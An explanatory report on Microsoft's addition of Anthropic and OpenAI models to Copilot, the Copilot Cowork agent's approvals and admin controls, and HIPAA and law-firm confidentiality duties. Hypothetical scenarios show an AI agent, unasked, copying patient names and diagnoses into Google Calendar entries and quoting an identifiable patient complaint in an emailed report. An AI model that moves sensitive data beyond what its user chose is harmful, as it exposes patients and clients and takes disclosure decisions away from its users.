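The single contract has an exception for some advanced Claude models, including Claude Fable 5. These models require Anthropic to keep data, and Microsoft says that Anthropic's terms then apply instead of its own. According to Everywan's summary of the documentation, Anthropic keeps most prompts and answers for up to 30 days and content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. The December change does not affect these models, which Microsoft leaves off by default everywhere until an administrator enables them. Critics would like Microsoft to treat every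 new supplier the same way.

Those critics object that a new company receives customers' data without anyone at the customer deciding that it should. Berry warned in January that processing by Anthropic might conflict with regulations or internal policies, such as global companies' requirements to keep data in a particular country. Jain made a similar point about OpenAI, which was added without changing how Copilot looked to users.

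Adding Anthropic and OpenAI as subprocessors is a larger change than adding another staffing firm, because they take in the text of prompts and documents on systems outside Microsoft's control. Microsoft could answer that customers have never approved its subprocessors one by one. Its February 2025 list already included dozens of companies, such as Akamai, which helped deliver any Microsoft online service. But most were staffing firms whose employees worked with data only on Microsoft's systems, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list.

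According to the list, Microsoft at that time automatically notified Microsoft 365 administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK when it updated the list, while administrators elsewhere had to sign up for notifications. American hospitals and brokerages had Claude on by default, and those that had not signed up received only the Message center notice.

The critics are right that silence counted as agreement. Any claim that the change caused harm is less convincing, since neither Berry nor Jain cites a case in which Anthropic or OpenAI lost or misused Copilot data. Customers could also refuse, and in January they lost little by doing so. Berry found that refusing removed the Claude-based agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint but left the rest of Copilot working.

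Customers who refuse have lost access to more features since then. Pupuweb describes a preview of AI features in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, in which EU and UK users see an error message if their organization has not allowed Anthropic. If Microsoft builds more features on outside models, cautious customers will lose more by refusing.

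## Copilot Cowork: an agent added to an existing subscription

Customers who refused Anthropic in the spring of 2026 also gave up Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that Microsoft was then testing inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft released Cowork to Copilot customers worldwide on June 16, 2026, and this time left it off until an administrator turned it on.

### What Cowork does

According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), Cowork sends and deletes email, schedules and declines meetings, posts in Teams, creates Office documents and moves files into new folders. Plugins, which are add-ons from Microsoft and other companies, connect it to outside services. At release they included Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the financial data companies Moody's and Morningstar.

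Copilot Chat can do some of this too. Microsoft (2026) said in October that Chat can take actions as well as answer questions, and that Cowork is for complex jobs with many steps. *Copilot Chat vs Copilot Cowork* (Lean, 2026) describes the choice as asking a question or handing over a whole job. Cowork runs on Microsoft's servers, so the job continues after the user shuts her laptop.

Cowork has the same permissions as the person who gave it the task, so it can search any folder that person can open and use what it finds.

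### One task, from request to sent email

Suppose the manager of a clinic has to move the monthly staff meeting. She asks Cowork to find a free hour next week, write an agenda from the unfinished items in last month's minutes, and email it to the staff. In the guide that Microsoft published for the preview, such a task runs roughly like this:

1. Cowork makes a plan and starts work, showing what it is doing, such as "Searching OneDrive". It does not need her approval to search or read.
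2. If it needs more information, for example because two files could be the minutes, it offers her a choice. She can skip the question, and Cowork continues with what it has.
3. It writes the agenda and saves it in a Cowork folder in her OneDrive, her personal file storage.
4. It shows her the new meeting time and asks for approval. She checks the details and approves.
5. It shows her the draft email and asks again. She checks the recipients and selects "Send".

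Microsoft tells users in its overview, "You approve each action before it happens," but the arrangement in the guide is looser. The manager can choose "Don't ask again" from a menu beside the button, and Cowork then stops asking about similar actions in that conversation. If several approvals are waiting, "Approve All" approves them all at once. If she cancels the email, Cowork continues with the rest of the request, but it has already moved the meeting. Some background work, such as running scripts, never appears as a step on the screen.

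With an approval screen, the paralegal in the earlier example would have seen the reply before it went to the client. But the screen would have helped only if she read the reply carefully, and a person who has approved fourteen routine messages will probably read the fifteenth quickly.

Users can also schedule tasks. When the manager sets up a weekly report, she can run it immediately and watch and approve the actions, or leave the first run for the scheduled time, when she may be busy. By September she could also have Cowork start a task whenever an email or Teams message arrived, so someone outside the clinic could trigger a task by writing to her.

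### The preview: on for customers who had enrolled

Microsoft opened Cowork to Frontier, its early-access program, on March 30, 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), notice MC1265767, set these conditions:

- The tenant was in Frontier, and the user had access to the program.
- The user had a paid Copilot license.
- The tenant allowed agents built by Microsoft.
- The tenant allowed Anthropic as a subprocessor.

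Cowork was on by default for tenants that met the conditions, and users could install it themselves from the Agent Store in the Copilot app. Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to take any action. In the EU, Cowork was off until an administrator enabled it, because of the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft did not mention the UK in its notice, but tenants there met the last condition only if an administrator had allowed Anthropic.

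Customers had to join Frontier to get Cowork early, so they had given some consent. But an organization that joined in February to try another feature had agreed to early access in general, before Cowork was offered. Duke University's IT office announced the agent to its users on May 7, nearly six weeks before general release, in *Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Other administrators wanted Cowork but could not find it. In *Enable a feature*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Roger (2026) had the licenses, had allowed Anthropic and had enabled Frontier for specific users, but still could not see Cowork. The administrator's own account may also have had to be in Frontier for Cowork to appear in the list of agents.

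### The release: off until an administrator turned on billing

At general release, Microsoft dropped the Frontier requirement and started requiring payment for usage. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* describes the agent as "off by default". Each user needs a Copilot license, which does not include Cowork usage, and an administrator has to turn on usage-based billing. Microsoft then charges for each task based on the model, the information retrieved, the tools and the running time.

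Microsoft announced the general release of Copilot Cowork on the day it happened, in *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026), notice MC1393471. People who had used the preview had free access until June 30, but would lose Cowork on July 1 if their organization had not set up billing. Customers on deferred release were due to get it from mid-July.

Giving notice on launch day did little harm, because an administrator who missed it still had no new agent in the tenant. This counts against the idea that agents simply appear in office software. Most Microsoft 365 users could not have used Cowork even if their administrator had turned on billing, because they had no Copilot license. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft had sold licenses for over 30 million people, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365 users.

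The released version initially ran on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available only in Frontier. European customers therefore normally still had to allow Anthropic as well as turn on billing. The December change to the Claude default will remove the need to allow Anthropic for many EU and EFTA customers, but they will still need licenses and billing.

Microsoft probably left Cowork off by default at least as much for financial reasons as out of caution. The announcement lists "off by default" under cost management, next to budgets and spending alerts, and customers will complain sooner about an unexpected bill than about a new app icon. The default still gave customers the chance to review the agent before anyone used it.

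A billing switch is still an odd place for that review, because the person who turns it on may work in IT or finance and be thinking about the budget. Usage-based billing also covers other AI features, so an administrator who enables it for one of those needs to check that Cowork is not included. Microsoft advised customers to limit billing to specific services.

### How the agent changed between June and December

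On November 17, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced the general release of Home, a starting page that brings Chat and Cowork together. If someone types a complicated request into Chat, Copilot may recommend moving it to Cowork, and does so if the user agrees. Staff who have never looked for an agent can now reach one by accepting a suggestion, provided their organization has given them access.

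Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview for Frontier customers in which Copilot looks through a user's email, meetings and chats and suggests tasks for Cowork. When the user picks one, Cowork starts on it. In another preview, Cowork splits a task among several models that work in parallel.

The list of models changed too. In one week in November, Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2. A brokerage that tested Cowork in June on Claude Opus 4.8 would have to test it again to know how it behaves on the new models. Administrators can turn off individual models, so a cautious firm can limit Cowork to the ones it has tested.

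Microsoft also says nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, up from more than half during the preview. That figure counts companies, regardless of how many people at each one use it.

### What administrators can control

Administrators could manage agents before Cowork existed. *New capabilities for AI admins from Ignite 2025* (Baroudi, 2025) described a registry of all the agents in a tenant, from which administrators could block or delete any of them. They could also allow agents only for certain groups, or only from certain kinds of publisher. Some controls that matter more to a regulated employer arrived after Cowork.

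| Control | When customers got it |
|---|---|
| Blocking agents and limiting them to groups | By December 2025 |
| Spending limits, audit log, legal search and inherited labels for Cowork | At release on June 16, 2026 |
| Retention and deletion rules for Cowork | Due June 22, 2026 |
| DLP for Cowork prompts and labeled files | Between September and early November 2026 |
| DLP policies limited to one department or region | Still in preview on December 1, 2026 |
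| DLP for files uploaded or linked in a prompt | Announced, but not available on December 1, 2026 |
| DLP for sensitive files without labels in Cowork | Planned for January 2027 |

During the preview, administrators managed Cowork on the same page as other agents and could offer it to everyone, limit it to certain groups or block it. At release, Microsoft (2026) replaced the installable agent with a switch inside the Copilot app, and billing became the main control over access. In *Control 4.15*, judeper's playbook for financial firms had listed where to find each preview setting and warned readers to check every step again before relying on it. The warning was justified, because a firm's written instructions for controlling Cowork could be out of date within three months.

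Administrators can also decide whether people without access see Cowork. Those who see it can request access from inside the app, according to Microsoft's administrator guide. A law firm that has not finished its review would do better to hide Cowork to avoid a queue of requests from partners.

An administrator can set spending limits for the whole tenant, a group or one person. At the standard price of one cent per credit, a task that uses 1,000 credits costs $10. Limits help prevent a scheduled task from running up a large bill, but they don't stop the agent from including a patient's diagnosis in an email that costs little to send.

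Administrators can make each Copilot Cowork plugin available to everyone, restrict it to chosen groups or block it. Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* notes that administrators cannot restrict a plugin by country, so an international bank would have to create a group for each country's staff. Every plugin for an outside service also raises the question of who receives the data, so approving Cowork should not mean approving all of these plugins.

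Cowork can also use websites through Microsoft's Edge browser. This feature was a Frontier preview at release, and it is off until an administrator enables it. *Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026) describes tests in August in which Cowork opened a hidden tab and worked there with the user's existing sign-ins. Some attempts failed, which is normal for a preview.

A nurse who is signed in to a web-based patient record system could therefore have Cowork use it. The hospital would not have to build a connection between the two, a step that often prompts a security review. Cowork obeys the hospital's lists of blocked and view-only sites, and it can use the browser only while the nurse's session is active, so it cannot work through patient records overnight. Hospitals should still leave this setting off until they have decided which sites are acceptable.

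The audit log records when someone starts a conversation with Cowork, uploads a file, or runs a scheduled or browser task. It can also show which files Cowork used and what labels they had. Lawyers searching for evidence can retrieve the full conversation, including the prompts. These records would help a firm find out how a wrong message came about. Microsoft's list of typical events doesn't include sending an email, though, so a firm could send a test message to see what the log shows.

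**Labels.** A document that Cowork creates from labeled material gets the label of its most sensitive source. Microsoft's June guide describes this for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook but does not mention Excel, where finance staff keep much of their confidential data. Users can change an inherited label, and can remove it unless the organization makes labels mandatory.

**DLP** was the most serious gap at release, when Microsoft listed it as "coming soon". A hospital that used DLP rules to keep labeled files out of Copilot could not rely on them for Cowork during the summer. In September, Microsoft (2026) planned a preview for that month and general release for October. By November 9 the rules covered Cowork, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026), a monthly review of Microsoft's data protection tools. The rules can stop Cowork from processing labeled files and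 emails, answering prompts that contain sensitive data, and sending such prompts to a web search.

Cowork inherits the DLP rules that customers already have for Copilot, so customers did not have to write new ones. Hoitingh advised checking how this affects staff before giving Cowork to more people, since a task that worked in August may now stop halfway.

Hoitingh's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), the December edition of the same review, reports that DLP rules still did not scan files that users uploaded or linked in a Copilot prompt. A paralegal could therefore attach a confidential contract even if a rule would have caught the same sensitive details pasted into the prompt. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let administrators keep sensitive files out of Cowork's answers even if nobody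 has labeled them. DLP rules can also fail, as one did with confidential emails in Copilot.

An organization that handles confidential data had good reason to wait until the autumn before turning Cowork on, and Microsoft's default made waiting easy.

### Files that too many people can open

The files Cowork can reach depend on permissions that many organizations have not reviewed for years. Redmond recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions in customers' tenants were "an unmanaged jungle" and security "happened through obscurity", meaning that files were safe because nobody knew where they were.

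Suppose a hospital's quality officer saved a spreadsheet of patient complaints in 2019. Two colleagues could not open it, so she shared it with everyone in the organization and forgot about it. Thousands of people can now open the file, but perhaps five know it exists.

Copilot Chat already made such a file easier to find. Cowork can also put its contents into a new document and send that to other people. Suppose a ward manager asks Cowork to write a report on waiting times and email it to an outside consultant. Cowork finds the spreadsheet and, in the report, quotes a complaint from it in enough detail to identify the patient. The manager sees the right recipient and a report that looks sensible, and approves the email.

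Cowork has not exceeded the manager's permissions. If the quality officer notices the next day and restricts her spreadsheet, the consultant still has the report. The spreadsheet had no label, so the report did not inherit one, and a rule based on labels could not catch it. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* described the same weakness in April, before DLP covered Cowork.

Microsoft can fairly reply that the hospital overshared the file and that an employee could have found and sent it without AI. But few employees would have spent an afternoon searching old folders for a report on waiting times. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* argued that every overshared library becomes part of the agent's working context unless administrators narrow access first. This slightly overstates the case, because Cowork searches for what a task needs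 and does not read everything. But administrators cannot predict what staff will ask for, so any of those libraries might matter.

Many organizations knew about oversharing before Cowork. IDM cites a Gartner survey in which 40% of organizations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of it. Microsoft now offers a weekly assessment that looks for overshared data, and Redmond considers the tools for fixing oversharing far better than they were in 2023.

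Hoitingh recommends treating agents like employees and giving them just enough rights to do their work. This is hard with Cowork because it starts with access to everything its user can open. To narrow this access, an administrator has to take access away from the user or use labels and DLP to block it from particular files. Somebody has to go through old folders, find out who owns them and ask who still needs them. A hospital can do this one department at a time and use the billing settings to give Cowork only to departments that have finished.

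## Hospitals: AI features that work but fall outside the HIPAA contract

Cleaning up permissions limits which files an agent can open, but a hospital must also satisfy HIPAA. A feature can work for staff and still fall outside the business associate agreement (BAA) that HIPAA requires. Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed list of such features for Claude.

### What HIPAA requires when an agent arrives

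The HIPAA Privacy Rule governs when a hospital may use protected health information (PHI) or disclose it to others. The Security Rule governs how a hospital protects electronic PHI. Neither rule was written with AI agents in mind, but an agent can affect several of the duties they impose. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, presents the two rules separately, with the Security Rule titled *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*.

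| Duty | Section | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A) | Assess accurately and thoroughly how electronic PHI could leak, change or become unavailable |
| Evaluation | 164.308(a)(8) | Check its safeguards periodically, and after changes that affect the security of electronic PHI |
| Access control | 164.312(a)(1) | Give access only to people and software that have access rights |
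| Unique identification | 164.312(a)(2)(i) | Give each user a unique name or number |
| Audit controls | 164.312(b) | Record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI |
| Minimum necessary | 164.502(b) | Make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires |
| BAA | 164.308(b), 164.314(a), 164.502(e) | Get written assurances from a supplier before it handles PHI |

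The evaluation duty matters most for software that changes after purchase. A hospital must review its safeguards if a new company starts receiving prompts or an agent gains the ability to email a patient's chart, but not if only the button layout changes. The hospital remains responsible for this review even if the supplier's notice reads "No compliance considerations identified".

The access rule, which dates from 2003, limits access to "those persons or software programs" with access rights. This supports the view that a hospital should decide whether an agent may open patient files, even when the nurse using it already can. A supplier could answer that the agent is only the nurse's tool, like a search box. That description is reasonable for software that finds a file when she asks, but less so for software that keeps working on a task after she has closed her laptop.

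The regulations also leave open whether an agent that works under a nurse's account is a separate user with its own identifier. Either way, the hospital has to review audit logs regularly, and it can't do that properly if the agent's actions look the same as the nurse's.

The regulations call some of these duties "addressable", including procedures for granting access. A small clinic may skip an addressable measure if it is not reasonable there, but it must write down why and use an equivalent one where that is reasonable. Risk analysis and unique identification are required of everyone.

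The minimum necessary rule has an exception for disclosures to health care providers, and requests by them, for treatment. The exception does not cover a hospital's internal use of its own data, so a hospital cannot rely on it to let an agent read every chart just because some of the agent's work is clinical.

A hospital needs a BAA with Microsoft, but not with Anthropic when Anthropic acts as Microsoft's subcontractor. Microsoft must get its own written assurances from Anthropic. Once it has them, the hospital can lawfully send PHI to Anthropic through Copilot, even though the hospital has no contract with Anthropic.

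Under the Security Rule, the hospital's BAA must require the supplier to follow the rule, make its subcontractors follow it too, and report security incidents. The BAA does not have to require notice of new features, so a hospital that wants notice has to negotiate for it.

### The stricter Security Rule is still a proposal

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rewrite of the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which is not yet in force. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions".

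Hospitals do not currently have to keep a formal inventory of their technology. The proposal would require a written inventory of the hardware, software and data that can create, receive, maintain or transmit electronic PHI, according to Bradley's *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025). Hospitals would also have to map how electronic PHI moves through the organization, and update both the inventory and the map at least once a year. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, adds that hospitals would have to update their risk analysis at least every 12 months, and whenever a change in their environment or operations might affect electronic PHI.

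Such a map would have gone out of date at least once in 2026 for an American hospital that left Copilot's defaults alone. The hospital would have needed to add a line to Anthropic in January and, if it was among Microsoft's "eligible customers", one to OpenAI in July. If it updated its map every December, the map would have lacked the first line for most of the year and the second for more than four months. The requirement to update the risk analysis after a change would therefore help more than the annual deadline, provided somebody noticed the change.

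A hospital can draw the map now. Current law already requires an accurate and thorough risk analysis, and it is hard to see how a hospital could do one without knowing where its PHI goes.

Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says HHS will likely finalize the rule in some form, despite strong industry opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that only the less controversial proposals will survive. The date could also slip again. As of July, HHS planned to publish a separate revision of the Privacy Rule in August 2026, but it didn't do so until November.

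The Privacy Rule revision is final and takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, writes that hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027, and longer to modify some existing BAAs. People could easily confuse this deadline with the July 2027 date for the Security Rule, which is only a target.

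Under the new Privacy Rule, hospitals will have 15 calendar days, down from 30, to give patients copies of their records, with one possible extension. Those records include anything the hospital uses to make decisions about the patient. If a doctor saves an AI summary and relies on it, the patient may well be entitled to a copy, so the hospital needs to know where the agent stored it.

HHS had also proposed to exempt some disclosures to health insurers from the minimum necessary rule. NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, described the exemption in April as covering care coordination for individual patients. A hospital should check the final wording before it lets an agent send insurers more data than they need.

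### Three outcomes in Anthropic's list

Besides supplying models to Microsoft, Anthropic sells Claude directly to organizations as Claude Enterprise. For each feature, Anthropic states whether staff can use it and whether the BAA covers it. The examples below apply to a hospital that has completed the whole HIPAA setup.

| Feature | Can staff use it? | Does the BAA cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | Yes |
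| Web search in chat | Yes | Yes |
| Cowork on a local computer | After an owner turns it on | Yes |
| Connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar | After an owner turns on each one | No |
| Claude in Chrome | After an owner turns it on | No |
| Local MCP servers | Yes, unless the hospital turns them off | No |
| Cowork in the cloud | No | Does not arise |
| Dispatch, an agent for background tasks | No | Does not arise |

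Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent and is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. A local session runs in the Claude program on an employee's computer, while a cloud session starts on the web or in the mobile app. Even a local session uses Anthropic's AI model and sends patient data to the company, so the hospital needs a BAA.

Claude in Chrome lets Claude work in an employee's web browser. Many hospital systems open in a browser, so a nurse could easily have a patient's chart on the screen when she asks Claude for help with something else. An owner, someone who manages the hospital's Claude account, should consider this before turning the feature on.

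Anthropic has a fair reason to offer features its BAA does not cover. It can promise to protect data it handles itself, but it cannot control what Google does with text that reaches a Google calendar. If it removed connectors, staff could not use them for work that doesn't involve patients, such as scheduling a budget meeting.

But this group is still the most dangerous of the three. Unlike an unavailable feature, which cannot leak anything, a feature that works without coverage depends on each employee remembering a rule. Anthropic's wording is "Process PHI only with a feature marked ✅ Covered," but few nurses will ever read the page that says so.

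Most of the uncovered features stay off until an owner turns them on, so the hospital can consider each one first. But employees can connect Claude to other tools through local MCP servers on their own computers without asking anybody, and programmers can use extensions that run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside popular code editors. Anthropic advises owners to tell staff to keep PHI out of both. The hospital can also turn off local MCP servers centrally, which is a better option.

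Coverage can also vary within a single feature. An artifact is a document or small app that Claude creates during a conversation. The BAA covers artifacts in chat, but not published artifact pages or artifacts in Cowork, even where it covers Cowork itself. It covers projects only in chat. It covers file creation unless Claude uses outside websites to create the files.

A hospital's programmers face a similar problem. Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, when they sign in with their Claude Enterprise accounts and connect directly to Anthropic. It does not cover the same agent if they reach it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform, so the hospital would need to check its contract with that cloud company.

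The list contains at least one contradiction. Anthropic says in one place that Claude Design is unavailable to HIPAA-ready organizations, and in another that an owner can turn it on but the BAA does not cover it. Either way, a hospital should keep PHI out of Claude Design.

Coverage is also a poor guide to whether a hospital should use a feature. Anthropic covers a mode in which Claude Code works without asking the user for permission, and a Cowork setting that approves actions automatically once an owner has allowed it. Anthropic states that "covered" means only that the BAA applies, and that the hospital must decide whether to allow the feature. A compliance officer who treats the check marks as safety ratings will approve too many features.

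### What an owner has to do first

Buying Claude Enterprise does not bring PHI under a BAA. The hospital has to complete several steps, some of which only the Primary Owner of its Claude account can carry out:

1. The Primary Owner opens the organization's settings, activates HIPAA compliance under "Data and privacy" and accepts Anthropic's BAA. This covers chat and the features that Anthropic lists with it.
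2. If staff will use Cowork or Claude Code, the Primary Owner applies a separate HIPAA configuration to both products.
3. An owner turns on Cowork in its own settings page, since it is off by default.

An owner can do the third step without the second. Cowork then works, but the BAA the hospital accepted does not cover it. A manager who asks whether the hospital has a contract with Anthropic will get a truthful "yes" and may conclude that the agent is safe to use with patient data.

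The HIPAA configuration also disables Cowork in the cloud, Dispatch, scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, and the ability to continue a Claude Code session from a phone. Without the configuration, staff can use the first two even though the BAA doesn't cover them. A hospital whose staff already rely on these features has an incentive to put off the configuration that would bring Cowork under the BAA. It would do better to apply it before anyone starts using the agent.

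The BAA covers only the organization that accepted it, so a hospital group with one Claude organization for its wards and another for its research institute has to accept it in each. Anthropic covers chat and the features listed with it under versions of the BAA accepted after December 2, 2025. For the API, which lets a hospital's own programs use Claude, the date is April 1, 2026, and the hospital must also ask Anthropic to turn on API access for PHI. A hospital that signed earlier should compare its version with the current list of covered features.

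Once Cowork is running, the hospital needs records of what it does. Anthropic makes local Cowork sessions available through its Compliance API, a tool for reviewing them, but the hospital has to turn on this access and can read each session for no more than 30 days. A patient might complain about a disclosure months later, so the hospital should save the records it expects to need.

Hospitals can also export Cowork activity to their own monitoring tools. By default, the export includes session content, and Anthropic's BAA does not cover it. A security team that wants to know how often staff use Cowork could end up with patients' diagnoses in its logs. The hospital can leave the content out, but it then has less evidence if something goes wrong.

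### A patient list and a calendar

Suppose a hospital has activated HIPAA compliance and accepted the BAA. An owner has also turned on the Google Calendar connector, because managers wanted help scheduling meetings. A nurse manager on a cardiac ward needs to arrange phone calls to patients who have just gone home.

1. She uploads a list of twelve patients to chat and asks which of them need a call this week. The list contains PHI, and the BAA covers chat.
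2. Claude names five patients and gives a reason for each call. The BAA still applies.
3. She connects her calendar. Claude can now look at her appointments, but the patient list has not gone to Google.
4. She asks when she is free on Thursday. If Claude requests only the appointments for that day, no patient data from the list goes to Google.
5. She types, "Put the calls in my calendar." Claude creates five entries, each with a patient's name and the reason for the call. The connector sends the entries to Google.

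Protected health information leaves the coverage of Anthropic's business associate agreement at the fifth step. Claude took patient names and diagnoses from earlier in the conversation and put them in the calendar entries because they made the entries more useful. The nurse manager did not type them into the calendar or choose to share them.

Whether the hospital has broken the law depends on which calendar account receives the entries. If the calendar belongs to the hospital's Google Workspace account, and the hospital has a BAA with Google that covers Calendar, that agreement protects the entries once they arrive. If she connected a personal account, no BAA covers them. Either way, colleagues who can see her calendar may be able to read why Mr. Alvarez needs a call.

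She could ask Claude to block two hours for "follow-up calls" and keep the names in the chat, which works as long as she checks the entry before it goes in. A hospital could make mistakes less likely by leaving the connector off for clinical staff, or by telling them to schedule in a new conversation, where Claude has no patient list to draw on.

The minimum necessary rule may also limit the first step, uploading the list. The BAA covers the whole list, but it doesn't relieve the hospital of its other duties. If she only needs to know whom to call, she should remove any insurance numbers and home addresses before uploading it.

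If she had used Cowork and the hospital had never applied the HIPAA configuration, she would have taken the protected health information outside the business associate agreement at the first step.

### Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft and Google also offer BAAs for their office suites. Microsoft includes its BAA in its standard data protection terms, so a hospital that buys Microsoft 365 under those terms does not have to sign another document. Google requires an administrator to accept its BAA in the Workspace settings, which is closer to Anthropic's approach and easier for a small clinic to miss.

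In 2025 both companies said hospitals could use their workplace assistants with PHI under these agreements. But Microsoft's BAA excluded the web searches that Copilot sends to Bing, its search engine. If a doctor asked Copilot about a rare drug reaction, Copilot could therefore have sent details of her patient to Bing without the BAA's protection. Anthropic's BAA covers web search in Claude, so a feature covered by one supplier may be excluded by another.

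Those statements came before Microsoft added Anthropic and OpenAI as subprocessors and released Copilot Cowork, so a hospital should check that the current terms cover each feature it plans to use, including the agent's plugins and browser use. An outside company that receives PHI through a plugin and handles it on the hospital's behalf needs its own BAA.

OpenAI's infrastructure lacks HITRUST certification, but HIPAA does not require it, so its absence does not by itself put PHI outside Microsoft's BAA. Using that infrastructure could still breach the hospital's own policy or a promise the hospital has made to an insurer.

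The advanced Claude models that retain data, such as Claude Fable 5, are harder to assess. Anthropic's BAA covers them when a hospital uses them in Claude Cowork with the HIPAA configuration. In Copilot they come under Anthropic's terms, so a hospital should not assume that Microsoft's BAA covers them. Accepting Anthropic's BAA for Claude Enterprise may not solve this, because Anthropic does not list Copilot among the services its BAA covers. A hospital should keep these models off in Copilot until it has written confirmation that a BAA covers them.

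Anthropic also has its own product for the Office programs, Claude for Microsoft 365. Staff can use it, but some of its features are still in testing and not covered by the BAA. Two nurses could both be using Claude on a Word document, one through Copilot under Microsoft's contract and the other through Anthropic's product with no coverage. Telling staff that "Claude is approved" would mislead the second nurse.

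### Agents in the patient record

Suppliers are adding agents to hospital record systems too. Epic, the largest supplier of these systems to American hospitals, announced three AI assistants in August 2025: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff.

Epic issues upgrades several times a year. Each hospital has its own version of the system, set up for its wards and clinics, and normally tests an upgrade before staff get it. The hospital therefore has more control over Epic than over Microsoft 365. Smaller practices often have less control. athenahealth, which mainly supplies doctors' offices, runs a single shared service and updates its customers together.

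An upgrade can include an agent that nobody can use until the hospital sets it up, for example by choosing which clinicians get it and which records it can read. Other changes reach users as soon as the upgrade goes live. Epic shares its release notes with customers but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot check which features are on by default, though they can for Copilot. Before each upgrade, a hospital should ask for a list of these features and test what happens if nobody changes a setting.

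HIPAA requires a hospital to name a security official responsible for its security policies, but it does not specify who approves a new agent. In a large hospital, the decision usually involves the IT department, the privacy office and the chief medical information officer, who is typically a doctor overseeing clinical software. But an agent can arrive as one item in a long upgrade, and the analyst who installs it may assume that someone has already approved it when nobody has.

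The reviewers' checks depend on the agent's job. Suppose an upgrade adds an agent that answers insurers' questions about bills, and an insurer asks whether a patient with a broken wrist had an X-ray. Because billing is not treatment, the minimum necessary rule applies to what the agent reads as well as what it sends. The agent needs the record of that visit but not the patient's psychiatric history. The hospital should limit the agent's access in advance, because a billing clerk who approves the reply can't see which records the agent read.

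Tightly limiting which records are available to an agent that summarizes charts for doctors could do harm. Without older records, the summary may leave out an allergy. The hospital has good reason to give this agent wider access, but only to the charts of patients the doctor is treating.

If an agent writes in the chart, the hospital must also meet section 164.312(c)(1), which requires it to protect electronic PHI from improper alteration. A wrong dose in a patient's record can mislead every clinician who reads it later. A doctor should approve each entry before it becomes part of the record, and the log should show that the agent drafted it.

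The hospital will already have a BAA with its record supplier, which may be broad enough to include the new agent. But the supplier can use PHI only as that BAA permits. If the agent runs on another company's AI model, the supplier also needs written assurances from that company before sending it PHI. The hospital should ask which company runs the model and whether the BAA covers every feature of the agent. If the supplier can't provide a list of covered features as specific as Anthropic's, the hospital can leave the agent off until it does.

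## Law firms: client confidences when the word processor changes

Under HIPAA, a hospital has one contract to look for, but a law firm's duties come from professional rules, court orders and clients' instructions, and they can differ from one client to the next. In May 2026 Microsoft changed which AI models could edit documents in Word, where many firms do most of their drafting.

Microsoft announced the change on April 30 in notice MC1296489. People with a paid Copilot license would be able to choose Anthropic's Claude models as well as OpenAI's when editing Word documents with Copilot. The rollout would start in mid-May and finish by the end of the month. Claude would be on by default except in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

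Microsoft was more candid here than in its notice about the Copilot app, where it identified no compliance considerations. It answered "Yes" to the question of whether the change altered how it processed existing customer data, and explained that Claude would process the content of documents. But it advised only European customers to review their privacy and compliance requirements, and only if they planned to turn Claude on. It asked customers elsewhere to tell their compliance teams about the change and showed them where to find the setting.

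### Two weeks to decide

American firms had about two weeks between the notice and the start of the rollout. Firms that had refused Anthropic when Microsoft made it a subprocessor in January didn't need to do anything. Those that had kept the January default had already allowed Claude in other parts of Copilot, and now had to decide whether to let it work on contracts, witness statements and letters of advice.

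A London firm with its own UK tenant could normally wait until it wanted Claude, but the London office of a New York firm would not have had that choice if it shared the New York tenant.

Microsoft's setting also fits poorly with how law firms work. Since late April, administrators had been able to allow Claude for some users and block it for others. But one associate may work in the morning for a bank that forbids outside AI and in the afternoon for a retailer that encourages it. To protect the bank's documents, the firm would have to block Claude for everyone who works on the bank's matters, or label the documents and use DLP rules to keep Copilot out of them altogether.

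At the same time, Microsoft was preparing to let Copilot work with tracked changes and comments in Word. According to a notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word*, it planned to release this feature on Windows and Mac between early June and early July. Lawyers use comments to discuss a draft among themselves, for example to record that the client would settle for $4 million. An associate who asks Copilot to tidy a clause may not realize that it can also work with those comments.

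"On by default" meant that lawyers could pick Claude. Copilot also has a default model, which it uses when nobody picks one, and that default kept changing. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reports that Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May, with Word due to follow later in the year. By August OpenAI had regained the default position in Copilot. A firm that only tells its lawyers not to select Claude therefore has to keep checking which model Copilot uses by default.

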